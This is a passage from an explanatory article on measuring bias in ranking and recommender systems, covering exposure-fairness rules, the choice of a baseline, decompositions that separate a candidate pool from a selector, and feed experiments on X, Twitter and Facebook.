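where $r_{uv}$ is the item's relevance score, $W_v$ is the number of pools that contain the item, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings that the operator tunes. In words, one part of the weight grows with relevance, and the other part shrinks as the item enters more pools. The system then draws a ranking from the Plackett–Luce distribution with these weights. With large $\alpha$ (and $\beta$ raised along with it) the result is close to an ordinary ranking by relevance. With $\alpha$ near zero only the second part matters, so rare items tend to come first. This is *inverse candidate frequency weighting*. Applied to the ten pools above with $\alpha$ near zero, it brings J down from 2.5 expected impressions to 1.01 and leaves the others between 0.91 and 1.12.

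They first tested it on simulated data with 2,000 users, 1,000 items and pools of 40, from which each user saw the top ten results. They made ten items far more likely than the others to enter pools and much less relevant. They measured inequality by the share of all views that went to the most-viewed 1% of items, which would be 1% under perfect equality. That share was more than 20% with random ordering, 6% at best with an older method that draws from the Plackett–Luce distribution by relevance alone, and 2% with the corrected weights.

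The second test used the German credit data, a public set of loan applicants labelled as good or bad risks. It had 200 candidates and pools of 15, with five results seen from each pool. Ten low-scoring candidates again entered pools unusually often. The corrected weights reduced the top 1% of candidates' share of views to below 3% with results of the same quality, while no other method got it below 12%. When the operator tolerated a share above 16%, the methods performed about equally well.

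In both tests, Bower and colleagues deliberately crowded the pools with irrelevant items, which is the problem their method corrects. The results therefore show that the correction works under those conditions, but not how common they are. An operator also has to estimate $W_v$ from an earlier period, because the items keep changing. No reweighting can equalise exposure completely, because an item that enters only one user's pool can get at most one impression from a single round of requests. When the pools are too uneven, the problem has to be fixed earlier, during candidate generation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) provides statistical guarantees that this stage selects enough relevant items from each group, since a pool that lacks them can be "irrecoverably unfair".

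### Exposure in proportion to merit

Equal exposure ignores whether anyone wants the item. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2026) gives the example of a film service that recommends niche films to a general audience. This makes the films' exposure more equal but serves the viewers less well. Merit-based exposure is meant to avoid this by giving more exposure to items that more people want.

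Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, start from six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who make this search would find the applicant relevant. Ranking by relevance puts the men in the top three places. If attention falls with rank $j$ as $1/\log(1+j)$, a standard assumption, the women get 45% less exposure than the men for a relevance that is 0.03 lower on average. (The paper puts the gap at 30%, which is roughly the difference between the two average exposures, 0.71 and 0.39, and not their ratio.)

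Their rule for two groups $G_0$ and $G_1$ is

$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(G_0)}{U(G_0)} = \frac{\text{Exposure}(G_1)}{U(G_1)},$$

where the numerators are average exposures and $U$ is average relevance. The women should therefore get 0.76/0.79, or 96%, of the men's exposure. A single fixed order can rarely hit such a target, so the method computes how often each applicant should appear in each place. It chooses the probabilities that are most useful to employers among those that satisfy the rule, and then shows different employers different orders.

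A rule of equal exposure would have nearly the same effect here and would make the ranking only slightly less useful to employers. But Singh and Joachims also consider a case where the women's relevance is only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, while the men's is about the same as before. Equal exposure would then put a nearly irrelevant applicant in roughly every second place.

The merit rule also works badly in that case. The men are now about 40 times as relevant, but no ranking of six people can give them more than 1.8 times the women's exposure. The rule therefore has no solution under the paper's feasibility condition, and an audit that applied it literally would find every possible selector biased towards the women. Singh and Joachims suggest adding items that belong to neither group, which widens the range of exposures a ranking can produce.

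The merit rule can also apply over time. *Equity of Attention* (2018) requires the attention an item accumulates over a series of rankings to be proportional to its accumulated relevance, so one list can be lopsided if later lists make up for it. According to *Beyond Exposure*, this kind of proportionality is the most common fairness measure in online ranking, though equal exposure need not bring equal income. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) objects that proportionality assumes all providers want the same thing from a ranking. Its own measure lets providers differ in how much weight they give to exposure and to sales.

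### When the merit scores carry the bias

The main objection to merit-based exposure is that the relevance scores may contain the bias the audit is meant to detect. In the lamp example, if the shop's records understate the appeal of workshop lamps as 0.30 instead of 0.60, the merit baseline for the workshops drops from 30% to 17.6%. A selector that shows their lamps 17.6% of the time then passes the test, and one that shows them 30% of the time appears to favour them. If the scores come from the selector itself, the test is circular, because any selector that gives exposure in proportion to its own scores will pass.

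Singh and Joachims say in a footnote that the women's disadvantage of 0.03 might come from 3% of employers being biased against women, but they do not address that problem. They also assume throughout that the true relevances are known. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) finds the same assumption in Fair-PG-Rank, a method that trains a ranker to follow the merit rule.

Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023), in *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, argue that researchers adopted relevance as a stand-in for worthiness because it was convenient. Its original purpose was to put results in a useful order, and for that the ratio between two scores hardly matters. For proportional exposure the ratio is everything. They set out five requirements for a score that is to guide exposure:

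- Worthier items get higher scores.
- The scores settle down as data accumulate.
- They vary little between runs.
- Their ratios match the ratios of true worth.
- Unbiased scores exist for every item.

They then simulated users clicking on ranked results, in two synthetic datasets and a dataset of Wikipedia articles, and estimated relevance from the clicks. The estimates met the first three requirements but failed the last two. The rank correlation between true and estimated relevance ranged from 0.09 to 0.27.

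The averages for whole groups were more accurate. In the Wikipedia data, the true ratio between the two groups was 1.04 and the estimated ratio was 1.02. This suggests that the merit baseline is safer for groups than for single items, but the test was easy for groups because their true relevance was almost equal in all three datasets and the simulated users had no prejudice against either. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023) examines the harder case, in which judgements of relevance favour one group. It analyses how this changes merit-based measures and proposes a correction.

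*Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) warns that even a fair ranking rule can amplify past inequities if the system measures merit by raw clicks, because clicks also depend on an item's position in the ranking.

Random error can also distort a selection when the scores favor neither group. *Signed Exposure* (2026) reports a partly simulated case in which a selector picks the top 10% of people by an estimate of how receptive they are. Doubling the random error in the women's estimates raised their exposure relative to men's from 0.62 to 0.90, although their true receptiveness had not changed. Noise spreads the scores out, so more of them land above a high cutoff. The average true receptiveness of the selected women fell from 1.60 to 1.24. The selector looked better against a baseline of equal exposure because it was measuring women less accurately.

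### Measuring merit some other way

One reply to the objection is to measure merit using a source other than the selector and its click logs, such as human ratings of the items. Balagopalan and colleagues describe this as costly and impossible to scale reliably, and outsiders find it hard to judge what another person was searching for. The ratings also depend on the instructions and on who the judges are. These are serious drawbacks for training a ranker. An audit needs far fewer ratings, so the cost is easier to bear, but the ratings are still somebody's judgement. Balagopalan and colleagues ask whose value a score represents, since applicants gain from being seen by employers who are likely to hire, while employers gain from seeing applicants who are likely to stay.

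Matched items remove the need for a merit score. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) changes the demographic details on a résumé and assumes that the résumé's relevance to a job posting stays about the same. It then counts how often a résumé drops out of the top results after the change. The duplicate posts on Bluesky were a natural version of this design, and experimenters have used matched job advertisements on platforms in the same way.

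The result is narrower, however, because the test detects only a response to the detail that changed. If a selector marks down career gaps, and women have more of them, the test finds no difference because both copies of the résumé contain the same gap. Matched pairs also can't be used to work out how much exposure a lamp that 60% of shoppers want should have next to one that 35% want. It therefore makes sense to use the two methods together. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) does this for hiring by checking which candidates stay on the shortlist after a demographic change and by comparing groups at equal merit.

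### Who chooses the baseline

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a recruiter who searches for qualified people and gets 80 men and 20 women. If 20% of all qualified people are women, the list has the same share of women as the pool, so the selector is neutral by the uniform baseline. Women's share is still 30 percentage points below what a standard of equal numbers would require, and someone who thinks that past barriers kept women from qualifying may call the result unfair for that reason.

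LinkedIn holds its models to a third standard, *predictive parity*, which requires that among people with the same score, the real outcome is equally common in every group. We can't tell from the 80 and the 20 whether the selector meets this standard, because that depends on how accurate the scores are. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that it may only maintain the status quo and call it a "conscious choice". They leave the wider aim of fairer outcomes to other parts of the product, such as messages alerting recruiters when women are underrepresented in a search.

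They put re-ranking in that second category too, although it would be merely neutral under the uniform baseline. In the system that Geyik and colleagues built for LinkedIn, a group's desired share of the results can be its share of the qualified candidates. At each place in the list, the simplest version checks whether a group is about to fall below its desired share, and if so picks that group's best remaining candidate. If the desired share for women is 20%, at least one of the first five places and at least two of the first ten go to women. In a live test, the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled without a significant change in business measures, and LinkedIn extended the system to all users of its recruiting product.

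The choice of baseline is easiest to see when there is no pool. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. That share could be compared with the share of women among actual chief executives (33.0%), their share of the population (49.8%) or an equal split (50.0%). In a larger test with race, religion and sexual orientation, the researchers kept the outputs fixed and replaced population shares with equal shares across categories. Between 12.8% and 40.0% of the results changed classification, depending on how large a deviation the researchers tolerated.

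Zheng and colleagues argue that equal shares are not a neutral fallback, because splitting a category in two raises its members' total share. They also argue that using the workforce figure must be justified, since it reflects past hiring and discrimination. Singh and Joachims think people may expect an image search for "CEO" to show men and women in their real proportions. The two positions are compatible, because Zheng and colleagues accept the workforce figure when the declared purpose is to depict the workforce, and an image search could have that purpose.

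In a similar case from recommender systems, *Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, 2020) compares the share of recommendations that a group of film directors or musicians receives with its share of past ratings. By this baseline, a recommender that reproduces the existing inequality is neutral. One common algorithm was still far from neutral, giving half of its recommendations to three film directors when the whole group of top directors they belonged to had only about 20% of the ratings. But past recommendations helped to produce those ratings, so the baseline itself may contain some of the selector's earlier bias.

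The organisation that runs the system usually chooses the baseline, and some baselines are better for the system's accuracy than others. In *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026), moving a news recommender closer to the editors' own mix of content improved its accuracy, while moving it towards a uniform mix generally reduced it. An operator therefore has a reason unrelated to fairness to prefer the editors' mix. Developers can also build a baseline into the pool. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) selects documents for a language model so that about half come from each of two gender groups, and anyone who later audits the model against a uniform pick from that pool also adopts the half-and-half target.

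After agreeing on a baseline, researchers still have to choose how to measure the distance from it. Rampisela describes two fairness measures that both run from 0 (fairest) to 1. For the same set of recommenders, one gave scores between 0 and 0.04, and the other between 0.6 and 1.

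## Why can the same selector look more or less biased with a different pool?

Two auditors who use the same baseline and measure can still get different bias figures for the same selector if they test it on different pools. In the two-number model, $p$ is group 1's share of the pool and $w$ is the selector's weight on group 1. With a uniform pick ($w=1$) as the baseline, a selector with $w=3$ raises group 1's share from 50% to 75% in a balanced pool, a bias of 25 percentage points. In a pool that is already 80% group 1, the same selector raises that share to only 92.3%, a bias of 12.3 points.

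In general the bias is

$$\frac{wp}{wp+1-p}-p.$$

The gap between group 1's share of the selections and its share of the pool is zero when the pool contains only one group, because the selector can't choose between groups. For $w=3$, the gap is largest, at 26.8 percentage points, when group 1 makes up about 37% of the pool.

The ranking bias from the Twitter study, output minus input, is a difference of this kind, so it changes with the pool even if the selector stays the same. It can also make the less biased of two selectors look more biased. A selector with $w=2$ shows a bias of 16.7 points on a balanced pool, while one with $w=3$ shows 12.3 points on the skewed pool.

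### Swapping the pool and the selector

Combining each pool with each selector gives four values of group 1's share:

| | Neutral selector (w = 1) | Biased selector (w = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced pool (p = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Skewed pool (p = 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.923 |

The total skew is 0.423, the rise from 0.50 to 0.923. If we change the pool first, the pool adds 0.30 and the selector then adds 0.123. If we change the selector first, it adds 0.25 and the pool then adds 0.173. The pool therefore accounts for 71% of the skew in the first calculation and 41% in the second. Both calculations are correct, so a company that sells selectors or supplies candidates could honestly publish whichever one attributes less of the skew to its own product.

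### The same problem with death rates and wages

Demographers and economists faced this problem long ago. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace their method for handling it to the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa. In 1955 Kitagawa split the difference between two populations' death rates into two parts. One came from the make-up of the populations (an older population has more deaths) and the other from different death rates among people of the same age, sex and race. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version for wages, based on linear regression, and neither cited Kitagawa. Kitagawa's method is a special case of theirs, for yes-or-no outcomes and categorical characteristics.

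Kitagawa also had a version with a third part, the interaction. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, gives the wage form of it. With a single characteristic $X$, such as years of experience, and a rate of pay $\beta$ for each year, the gap between groups A and B is

$$(\bar X_A-\bar X_B)\,\beta_B+\bar X_B\,(\beta_A-\beta_B)+(\bar X_A-\bar X_B)(\beta_A-\beta_B).$$

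Suppose members of group A average 12 years of experience and earn $2 an hour for each year, while members of group B average 8 years and earn $1 an hour for each year. Their average hourly wages are $24 and $8, a gap of $16. If B had A's experience but kept its own pay rate, its average wage would rise by $4. If B had A's pay rate but kept its own experience, its average wage would rise by $8. The remaining $4 is the interaction, which B gains only if it has both A's experience and A's pay rate. The full version of this decomposition includes many characteristics and an intercept.

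The interaction changes sign if we start from A. With B's experience, A would lose $8, and with B's rate of pay, A would lose $12. These losses total $20, so the interaction is now −$4.

For the swap, the pool takes the place of experience and the selector takes the place of the rate of pay. Starting from the balanced pool and neutral selector,

$$0.423=0.30+0.25-0.127.$$

Starting from the skewed system gives 0.173 and 0.123, the figures from the earlier repair example, with an interaction of +0.127. An auditor who can run the selector has an advantage over the economist, who has to estimate what B would earn at A's rate of pay. The auditor can run the selector on the other pool and measure the result.

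*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) recounts two arguments by Biewen (2012) for keeping the interaction as a separate term. The first is that the interaction is a joint effect that nobody can divide. Instant coffee needs both powder and water, but a two-part decomposition would credit the pleasure of drinking it to one or the other, depending on which went into the cup first. The second is that a three-part decomposition doesn't depend on the order of the changes. That is true, but it still depends on the starting point, as the change of sign in the wage example shows.

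The appropriate starting point depends on the purpose. An operator deciding what to repair should start from the system as it is, because the effects then show what each repair would achieve alone. Someone explaining how the skew arose relative to a baseline has more reason to start from the baseline.

### Averaging over both orders

A common way to get a single figure for each component is to average its effect over both orders. The pool's effect is then the mean of 0.30 and 0.173, or about 0.237, and the selector's is the mean of 0.123 and 0.25, or about 0.187. These averages are called *Shapley values*, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Under it, each participant receives the average of what they add over all the orders in which participants could join.

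With two components, this is the same as Kitagawa's two-part formula, which weights each difference by the average of the two populations. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) uses the Shapley value to build a general framework for decompositions. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends this decomposition for quantities that combine their inputs non-linearly, where the parts otherwise may not add up to the whole.

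With the average, the parts add up to the total skew, and nobody can gain by choosing the order. But it splits the interaction equally between the pool and the selector by convention, and no measurement of the system could support giving the pool half rather than a third. The pool's 0.237 is its effect from the balanced start, 0.30, plus half of the interaction of −0.127, and the selector gets the other half. The equal split comes from one of the conditions that define Shapley values, that interchangeable participants receive the same amount.

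Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Who's responsible?*, use Shapley values to divide responsibility between a learning algorithm and its training data, rather than a candidate pool. They trained a model to classify the gender of faces on 1,000 photographs, of which 21% showed women and 5% Black people. On a balanced test set, the model was 22.9 points more accurate for white men than for Black women. They attributed 22.1 of these points to the algorithm and the rest to the data.

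This result is weaker than it sounds because it depends heavily on the baseline, an algorithm that stays perfectly even whatever its training data, such as one that always gives the same answer. The algorithm's part is its average shortfall from that ideal over training sets of all sizes, so it includes any unevenness already present with little data. The model also took its inputs from a network that others had trained on more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities. If those pictures made the network worse at distinguishing Black women's faces, the algorithm's part includes that effect too.

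An average over hypothetical conditions can also disagree with the actual result. In a test on predicting ovarian cancer, Yona and colleagues compared a random forest with logistic regression, a simpler model. The random forest was less accurate when trained on the full training set (69.0% against 71.9%). But its Shapley value relative to logistic regression was positive, because that value averages over training sets of different sizes and the random forest did better on smaller ones. Someone choosing a model to train on the full set would want the full-set comparison.

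### The interaction depends on the scale

Since the output odds are $w$ times the pool odds, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln(\text{output odds})=\ln w+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The skewed pool now adds ln 4, or 1.386, and the biased selector adds ln 3, or 1.099. Together they add ln 12, or 2.485, in either order. The interaction has disappeared, and the selector's effect is the same in every pool. The four shares haven't changed, so whether there is an interaction depends on how one measures the output.

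A third scale, the fraction of its exposure that group 2 loses, reverses the original comparison. In the balanced pool, the selector cuts group 2's share from 50% to 25%, a loss of half. In the skewed pool, it cuts the share from 20% to 7.7%, a loss of 62%. The selector therefore looks half as biased in the skewed pool in percentage points, equally biased in log-odds, and more harmful in relative loss. Log-odds describe the selector best because they recover $w$. But a shop or a news site depends on its share of clicks, so an auditor who cares about the consequences should report shares as well.

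An auditor also has to calculate the log-odds separately for each request. Suppose the pool is 20% group 1 for half of the requests and 80% for the other half. With $w=3$, group 1 gets 42.9% of the picks in the first half and 92.3% in the second, or 67.6% overall. If the auditor compares this overall figure with the average pool, which is 50% group 1, the selector appears to have a weight of 2.1. If every pool had been evenly balanced, the auditor would have found 3 for the same selector. Averaging the log-odds from the two halves gives the right answer. The sum is also exact only for a single pick. If the system shows every candidate, each group's share of the list equals its share of the pool whatever $w$ is.

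### A selector that reacts to rarity

Some selectors have no constant $w$ to find. Consider one that always gives group 1 half of the picks, as a re-ranker with a fixed target of 50% would. To do this it has to favour whichever group is rarer in the pool:

| Group 1's share of the pool | Neutral selector | Rarity selector | Selector effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
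| 80% | 80% | 50% | −30 points |

An auditor who tests this selector on a balanced pool would call it neutral, and auditors who use the other two pools would disagree about which group it favours. Changing the scale doesn't resolve this, because any sensible scale keeps larger shares above smaller ones. Positive effects stay positive and negative ones stay negative, so the effect can't be the same in every pool.

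The Shapley value gives a strange answer for this selector. Moving from the balanced pool and neutral selector to the 80% pool and rarity selector leaves group 1's share at 50%. If the pool changes first, the share rises by 30 points, then falls by 30 when the selector changes. If the selector changes first, neither change has any effect. The Shapley value averages the two orders, giving +15 points for the pool and −15 for the selector, which doesn't match the effects in either order.

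Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, raise this objection to averaging in general. An average near zero may mean that both effects are small, or that they are large and have opposite signs. They also show that the sign can flip in real data. They took records of 3,429 patients in intensive care and divided the difference between men's and women's death rates into a part due to the patients' condition on admission and a remainder. Among patients with a moderately raised heart rate, the men's condition raised their death rate by 2.1 points according to a model fitted to women, and lowered it by 0.7 according to a model fitted to men. (The second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.)

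The study repeated this for 139 subsets of the patients. At least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level, even though the test was lenient and required only one of the two opposing estimates to differ clearly from zero. The subsets also overlap heavily, since 100 of them are random samples from the same patients. The study is good evidence that reversals occur but doesn't show how common they are elsewhere. Learned rankers are flexible models like TabPFN, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a selector's effect has the same sign in every pool.

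### Fair components can make an unfair system

The selector itself often consists of several models, which gives the same problem a second place to arise. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, give the example of a book recommender that multiplies a predicted chance of a click by a predicted rating:

| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
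|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted clicks | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking by either prediction alone puts one book from each group in the top two. If the top two places bring equal exposure, and so do the bottom two, each model is fair by this measure. But ranking by the product of the two predictions puts both white authors in the top two.

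Logarithms help explain why, because multiplying scores adds their logarithms. The average logarithm is lower for the non-white authors in both of the first two rows (the geometric means are 0.20 and 0.245), so each model already had a difference between the groups that didn't show up in its ranking. Wang and colleagues prove that the problem can't arise if the two groups have the same median log score in each model and the log scores and their sums are symmetrically distributed. This is because the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) had already shown in *Fairness Under Composition* that classifiers fair in isolation may not form a fair system, and that a careful designer can build a fair system from parts that seem unfair.

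Wang and colleagues find out which model to repair by simulating the repair, without retraining anything. They sort each group's items by the model's score, give every item in one group the score of the item at the same rank in the other, and recompute the final ranking. In one simulation with two models that both favoured group A, group A's share of exposure was 52.8 points larger than group B's. Correcting only the first model removed 4.2 points of this gap and correcting only the second removed 15.7, but correcting both removed 56.5, slightly more than the whole gap. Correcting the first model therefore removes 4.2 points if it is done before correcting the second, and 40.8 if it is done after.

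Correcting one model can also reduce the gap more than correcting both. In another simulation, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions for group B. A lighter correction, which rescales each group's scores to the same mean and spread, reduced the original gap of 54.0 points to 23.1 when applied only to the first model, to 15.3 when applied only to the second, and to 39.0 when applied to both.

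The interaction was much smaller in a large deployed recommender that combined a model of clicks with two models of user satisfaction. The system ranked a clicked item above an unclicked item from the other group 58.6% of the time when the clicked item came from group A and 74.1% of the time when it came from group B, a gap of 15.5 points. Correcting one model at a time narrowed the gap by 6.6, 7.8 and 3.0 points, or 17.4 in total. Correcting all three together shifted it by 17.8 points, which left group A ahead by 2.4. The published table gives the final gap without its sign, which makes the repairs look less additive than they were. The order of repair hardly matters in this system, although the simulations show that one can't know this without running the combinations.

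### How to run the swap

The swap needs one set of requests and four runs:

1. the existing pools with the existing selector;
2. the existing pools with the reference selector;
3. the reference pools with the existing selector;
4. the reference pools with the reference selector.

If the reference selector picks uniformly at random, the second and fourth runs need no model, because each group's expected share of the picks is its share of the pool. The auditor could build the reference pools with another retriever or by replacing some candidates until the groups are balanced. The replacements should be about as relevant as the items they replace, or the swap will change the quality of a group's candidates along with their number. The pools should keep their original size. If the selector reads the candidates as a list, the auditor should shuffle them, because a position effect could otherwise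 be mistaken for a pool effect.

The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty is the *bootstrap*. The auditor draws requests at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the old one, then recalculates both effects and the interaction. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows how precise each figure is. The four results for each request should stay together in the resampling, since they are related. Running the selector many times on the same few pools can't replace this method, because it leaves out the variation between pools. Jann warns of a similar mistake in wage studies, where researchers treat the workers' characteristics as fixed although they come from a sample. This mainly understates the uncertainty of the part that the characteristics explain, which corresponds to the pool effect.

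The interaction is harder to measure than either effect because it combines the errors of all four runs. In the example, with 1,000 independent picks in each run, its standard error would be about 2.6 points, so the auditor would easily detect the 12.7-point interaction but could miss a 3-point one.

If the interaction is large, the report should give all four shares, because readers can work out every other figure from them. Quintero and colleagues recommend that analysts always publish the results for both reference groups. For the swap, the report would state that the pool accounts for 17 to 30 points and the selector for 12 to 25. If someone needs a single number, for instance to divide the cost of a repair between two teams, the report can add a Shapley value, which averages the effect over the two orders, but it should keep the ranges. It is better to leave the average out if an effect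 has opposite signs in the two orders. An operator who can change only the selector needs just the selector's effect on the existing pools, which is 12.3 points.

The method extends to longer chains, but the number of runs doubles with each component. A retriever, a ranker and a re-ranker have eight combinations and six possible orders. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, so auditors usually have to estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders.

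## What do experiments on platforms show that records cannot?

To swap pools and selectors, an auditor has to run the selector on pools they choose, and on a social network only the company can do that. Records like those of Bakshy and colleagues don't include the feed the same people would have received under a different ranking. An experiment produces that feed, for real or simulated users.

A *counterfactual audit* changes one component or attribute, holds the rest fixed and compares the outputs. On a platform the pool depends on the user, so the chance that the selector picks item $i$ is

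$$\pi(i \mid x, C(x)),$$

where $x$ stands for the user and their history, and $C(x)$ is the pool gathered for them. An experimenter can change any of four things, and in each case something else may change along with it:

| What changes | Example | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| The selector | A feed with the newest posts first | The pool, if the ranked feed adds posts from elsewhere |
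| The pool | A feed without reshared posts | The mix of topics in the pool |
| One attribute of an item | Two advertisements for similar jobs at different companies | Whatever people associate with that attribute |
| The simulated user | Bots with the same past and different behaviour | The pool and the selector's response to it |

The last design separates the two biases least effectively. Since $x$ appears twice in the formula, changing only the user still changes both the pool and how the selector treats it.

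### X, with the ranking switched on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, report an experiment that they ran in the summer of 2023 without the company's help. They randomly assigned US users to X's ranked For You feed or its chronological Following feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Several hundred participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed:

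| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |

As in other comparisons of X's two feeds, these differences don't isolate the selector's effect, because the extra conservative posts could come from the ranker's choices among followed accounts, from the accounts that the ranked feed added, or from both.

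The chronological feed also gives more space to accounts that post more often. Someone who follows a newspaper with 30 posts a day and 30 friends with one each gets half of that feed from the newspaper, but only about 3% if a ranker gives every account equal exposure. Part of the drop in news posts may therefore reflect a correction for frequent posting rather than a bias against news. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) also found that news outlets were much more dominant in Twitter's chronological timeline than in its ranked one.

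Among people who had used the chronological feed before the study, those who moved to the ranked feed shifted towards conservative policy priorities by 0.11 standard deviations compared with those who stayed. Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues explain this mainly by a change in the pool. The ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, and they kept following them. To isolate this change, the team compared participants' chronological feeds after the experiment, so that the selector was the same for everyone. Among people who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed ended up 9.0 percentage points higher for those assigned to the ranked feed. The 95% interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, but the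 groups did not differ in this way before the experiment.

Someone with only the records would probably have attributed those 9 points to the users' own choice of accounts. The experiment shows that the ranking changed whom they followed. It also suggests that switching a ranking off can appear to do nothing because the pool it helped to build is still there. The contrast between switching the ranking on and switching it off is less certain than either result alone, because participants had chosen their original feed themselves and the two groups may differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

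A cleaner way to change only the selector is to reorder the posts a platform has already delivered. Gauthier and colleagues mention an independent study that did this on X with a browser extension. The extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in the ranked feed, which affected how people felt about the two parties. The pool in this design is whatever X sent, at least until users' reactions begin to change what X sends next.

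### Four years without ranking on Twitter

Twitter had run a much longer experiment itself. When it introduced ranked timelines in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological version and chose another random 4% as the comparison group. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, used these groups to study 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Their measure of amplification for a set of tweets $T$ is

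$$A(T)=\frac{\text{share of the ranked group who saw a tweet in } T}{\text{share of the chronological group who saw one}}-1.$$

Amplification of 0% means the tweets reach equal shares of both groups, and 100% means they reach twice as large a share of the group with ranking. In every one of the seven countries except Germany, ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was largest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives, 43% for the Liberals) and the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives, 112% for Labour).

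An individual politician's party was not significantly related to that politician's amplification. This is compatible with the party-level result because a party's reach counts each user once. Suppose each of two parties has two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 users without ranking and 200 with it. Every politician's amplification is 100%. Without ranking, no audiences overlap, so each party reaches 200 users. If ranking shows one party's politicians to different users, that party reaches 400, an amplification of 100%. If it shows the other party's politicians to many of the same users, that party might reach only 250, an amplification of 25%. The party figures therefore don't show that Twitter boosted individual conservatives more than other politicians.

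The pool changed here too, because the ranked timeline could include tweets from outside a user's network, most often ones that somebody they followed had liked. The chronological timeline showed only tweets and retweets from followed accounts. The published amplification figures therefore combine the effects of a different order and a wider pool, without separating them. The groups had also used different timelines for up to four years. If Twitter's ranking influenced whom people followed, as X's did in 2023, the accounts the two groups followed had probably diverged as well. The percentages are best read as the effect of the whole ranked-timeline feature. They may understate that effect, since people in the ranked group could switch to seeing the newest tweets first and still be counted in that group.

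### Facebook in the autumn of 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta on a similar test around the 2020 US election, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). For three months, some saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual ranking.

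On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, from a base of less than 3%, and cut uncivil content by almost half, as Prithvi Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People spent much less time on the platform but showed no detectable change in polarization.

Whether this comparison isolates the effect of the ranking depends on which posts the chronological feed drew from. In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles*, Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder (2023) argue that comparison with a chronological feed supports no strong conclusion about the ranking unless we know the inventory, meaning the posts eligible to appear. Facebook's inventory includes every post from a person's groups and Pages, and it works well only if a ranker hides most of them.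 A chronological feed of friends' original posts would probably have performed very differently. A critic quoted by Stars and Stripes (2023) made a related point, saying that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined huge groups that would have flooded a chronological feed. Both objections describe an interaction, in which the effect of removing the ranker depends on a pool that Facebook had built up for use with one.

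The same project also ran an experiment that changed the pool. It removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds and left the ranking alone. Taken together, the two experiments fill three of the four cells in the swap. The figures are the share of what people saw that came from like-minded sources, meaning friends, groups and Pages that Meta's classifier predicted to share the user's politics:

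| | Facebook's ranking | Newest posts first |
|---|---|---|
| With reshared posts | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Without reshared posts | 51.1% | not tested |

Changing the selector lowered the share by 5.6 points, and changing the pool lowered it by 2.6. If the two effects simply added up, the share in the missing fourth feed would be 45.5%, but nobody can tell without testing that feed. Both changes also affected more than the political balance. In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann, 2023), Andrew Guess, one of the lead researchers, said that most political news in people's feeds came from reshares. The feeds without reshares had less political content of every kind, and the participants in that experiment knew less about the week's news.

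### When the platform changes during the test

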